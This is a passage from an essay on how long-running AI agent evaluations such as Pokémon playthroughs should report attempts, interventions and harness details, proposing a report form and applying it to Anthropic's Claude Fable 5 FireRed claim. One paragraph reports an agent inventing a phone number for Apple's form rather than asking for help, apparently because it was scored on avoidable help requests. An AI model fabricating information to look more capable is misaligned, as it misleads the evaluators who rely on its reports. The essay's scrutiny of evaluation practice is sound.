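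This omission makes sense for the tests that the checklist and the leaderboard were designed for. The leaderboard team carried out 21,730 short runs on hundreds of virtual machines, and nobody was watching each one to give hints. A run that lasts for weeks usually has someone watching who can give them.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum standard that includes reporting the frequency of interventions. This is an improvement, but a count alone does not measure how much the help contributed. The standard also separates results that an agent technically achieved from results that also followed the rules, which is more useful here because it gives testers a place to report an unintended route.

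Kapoor and colleagues ask for much more detail about human help, and they tried out their own advice. They had Claude Opus 4.6, in the OpenClaw harness, build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with five interventions. Four had causes that the researchers did not blame on the agent:

- OpenClaw crashed and needed a restart;
- Apple blocks software from clicking on certain security messages;
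- a person had to approve the final release.

The fifth intervention came when the agent could not find login details it already had, and a team member suggested reusing them. The researchers counted only this one as avoidable. They acknowledge that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgement call. One could reasonably disagree, because OpenClaw was the harness and therefore part of the agent. Readers can dispute the classification only because the researchers recorded the cause of each intervention.

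The logs also showed a problem that was not in the list of interventions. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help. The researchers had told it that it would be judged on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. Rewarding a low number of interventions may therefore lead an agent to hide its difficulties.

Even careful researchers can lose track of human help when the original report is vague. Kapoor and colleagues' survey of earlier projects describes Claude Plays Pokémon as a task with human intervention, but its table of the same projects lists the human role as setup only. The two descriptions may fit different runs, which is a good reason to report each run separately.

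### A one-page report form

The following form takes the useful parts of these standards and adds what a long run needs. An operator should write "none" or "not recorded" rather than leave a field blank, because a blank could mean either.

| Entry | What to write | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name, provider, dates, reasoning setting, and any other model that answered | A change of model creates a different agent |
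| Prompt | Full text of all instructions, including those for helper models | Prompts can contain a walkthrough or fixes for known obstacles |
| Observations | Everything the harness sent at each step, and whether the game paused | Coordinates or a map can do the work of reading the screen |
| Tools | Every tool, its description, and the most button presses allowed per step | A route finder does some of the planning, and longer sequences lower the step count |
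| Memory | How notes and compaction worked, and anything kept from earlier runs | An agent may start with knowledge it did not acquire in this run |
| All attempts | A numbered list, including trial runs and abandoned runs, with the result of each | One success in one attempt means something different from one in 20 |
| Budget | The limits set in advance, and the steps, hours, tokens and money used | Another agent needs the same limits for a fair comparison |
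| Interventions | The time, the exact words or action, and the reason | A reader can judge the help without relying on the operator's label |
| Harness changes | Version at the start and end, and each change during or between attempts | Progress may come from the change and not from the model |
| Scores | The scoring rule, the step and time of each milestone, and any unintended route | A single final result hides where the agent struggled |
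| Logs | Where they are, what is missing, who checked them, and who could block publication | Other people can check every entry above |

The dates in the model entry matter because, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found, some providers replace a model without changing its name or telling anyone. The other models in the entry matter because Anthropic has Claude Opus 4.8 answer certain requests to Claude Fable 5, mainly ones about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A Pokémon run is unlikely to trigger this, but readers should be able to rule it out from the report.

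The last entry records who could block publication, because evaluators can be more or less independent. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and says its conclusions did not change. But it also warns that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, and that readers should therefore not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

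Trial runs belong in the list of attempts for a similar reason. Kapoor and colleagues did two before their App Store test and fixed several faults they found. This was sensible preparation, and readers can take it into account if they know about it.

### The form for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed consists of one sentence in the model's launch announcement and a captioned 52-second video. The form below is filled in with the information from that announcement.

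| Entry | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Fable 5, with no reasoning setting for this run |
| Prompt | Not published |
| Observations | Raw screenshots only, with no maps or extra game-state data. Not stated whether the game paused |
| Tools | No navigation aids. No list of the tools it did have |
| Memory | Not stated for this run |
| All attempts | Not stated |
| Budget | No limits, steps, hours, tokens or cost |
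| Interventions | Not stated |
| Harness changes | "Minimal" harness, with no code or version history |
| Scores | Finished the game, with no times or steps for milestones |
| Logs | A time-lapse video |

Hu, who replicated the run as far as the first badge, searched for the missing details in July 2026 and found no code, step count, token count, cost or number of attempts. Anthropic may have published some of these details since then.

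The entry for memory shows how much a reader has to guess. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic describes how Fable 5 benefited from file-based notes in another game, Slay the Spire, but it does not connect those notes to the Pokémon run. Hu inferred that the FireRed harness probably had both notes and summaries, since no context window could hold a whole playthrough. That inference is sensible, but it does not establish whether the notes were empty at the start.

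The 52-second video cannot replace a log. Hu estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of decisions. Even at 60 frames a second, the video would contain only 3,120 frames, or about one for every ten decisions in a run of 30,000. The video also shows the game but not the text the model received, so viewers would not see a hint in that text.

### The runs that nobody publishes

The number of attempts is the most serious gap in the form, because nobody outside the company can work it out. The announcement is equally consistent with one attempt and with 20. If Fable 5 succeeded in its only attempt, its success rate could be almost anything. If the published run was the only success in 20 attempts, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, and we could be fairly confident that the agent usually fails.

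A company can also select its results across games. If it tries a new model once on each of 20 games, with a 10 per cent chance of success in each, it has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. Reporting "one attempt" for the published game would be honest but still misleading. The list of attempts should therefore include the other games the company tried with the same model and harness.

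A team can mislead viewers without intending to, because it naturally shows its most impressive result, and a run that stalled in the third town makes a dull video. Viewers learned that Anthropic's publicised run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a poor guide to the model's later play only because the stream that followed was public from the beginning.

One success can be enough for some claims. Kapoor and colleagues argue that an early demonstration of what an agent can do under good conditions gives governments and companies time to prepare, even if the agent usually fails. A best-case result is useful for this purpose as long as it is labeled as one. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend adding a success rate for a given budget where possible. An operator can prevent most of the remaining confusion by announcing each attempt before it starts and publishing how it ended.

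### Should a launch announcement say more?

Developers have good reasons to keep such claims short. A launch announcement covers many results for a general audience, and few readers want the system prompt of a Pokémon harness. Anthropic mentioned FireRed as an example of Fable 5 needing less support from a harness, not as a benchmark score. Publishing the full log would also add another walkthrough to future models' training data. Customers who doubt the claim can test it themselves. Hu did so for $73.50 and concluded that Anthropic's wording was accurate.

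The possibility of replication is a weaker defence than it looks. Hu paid for a run that won one badge out of eight, and estimates that a full game would cost thousands of dollars. Hu also had to guess at details missing from the description of the harness, and chose the harsher option each time. If the agent had failed, nobody could have known whether the original claim or Hu's guesses were wrong. Even a successful replication cannot show how many times Anthropic tried or whether a person helped.

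Anthropic also states that earlier Claude models needed a complex harness and struggled even with extra tools. To judge this comparison, a reader needs to know whether the earlier models had as many attempts and as large a budget as the newer one.

The announcement had room for more detail on the Pokémon claim. It has a footnote that explains how Anthropic scored four cybersecurity tests, and it sends readers to a separate system card for the details of other evaluations. A similar footnote could have given the number of attempts, the steps, the cost and any interventions, with a link to the completed form. If Anthropic did not want to publish the logs, it could have let an independent checker read them, as Kirgis and colleagues suggest for companies worried about trade secrets or contamination.
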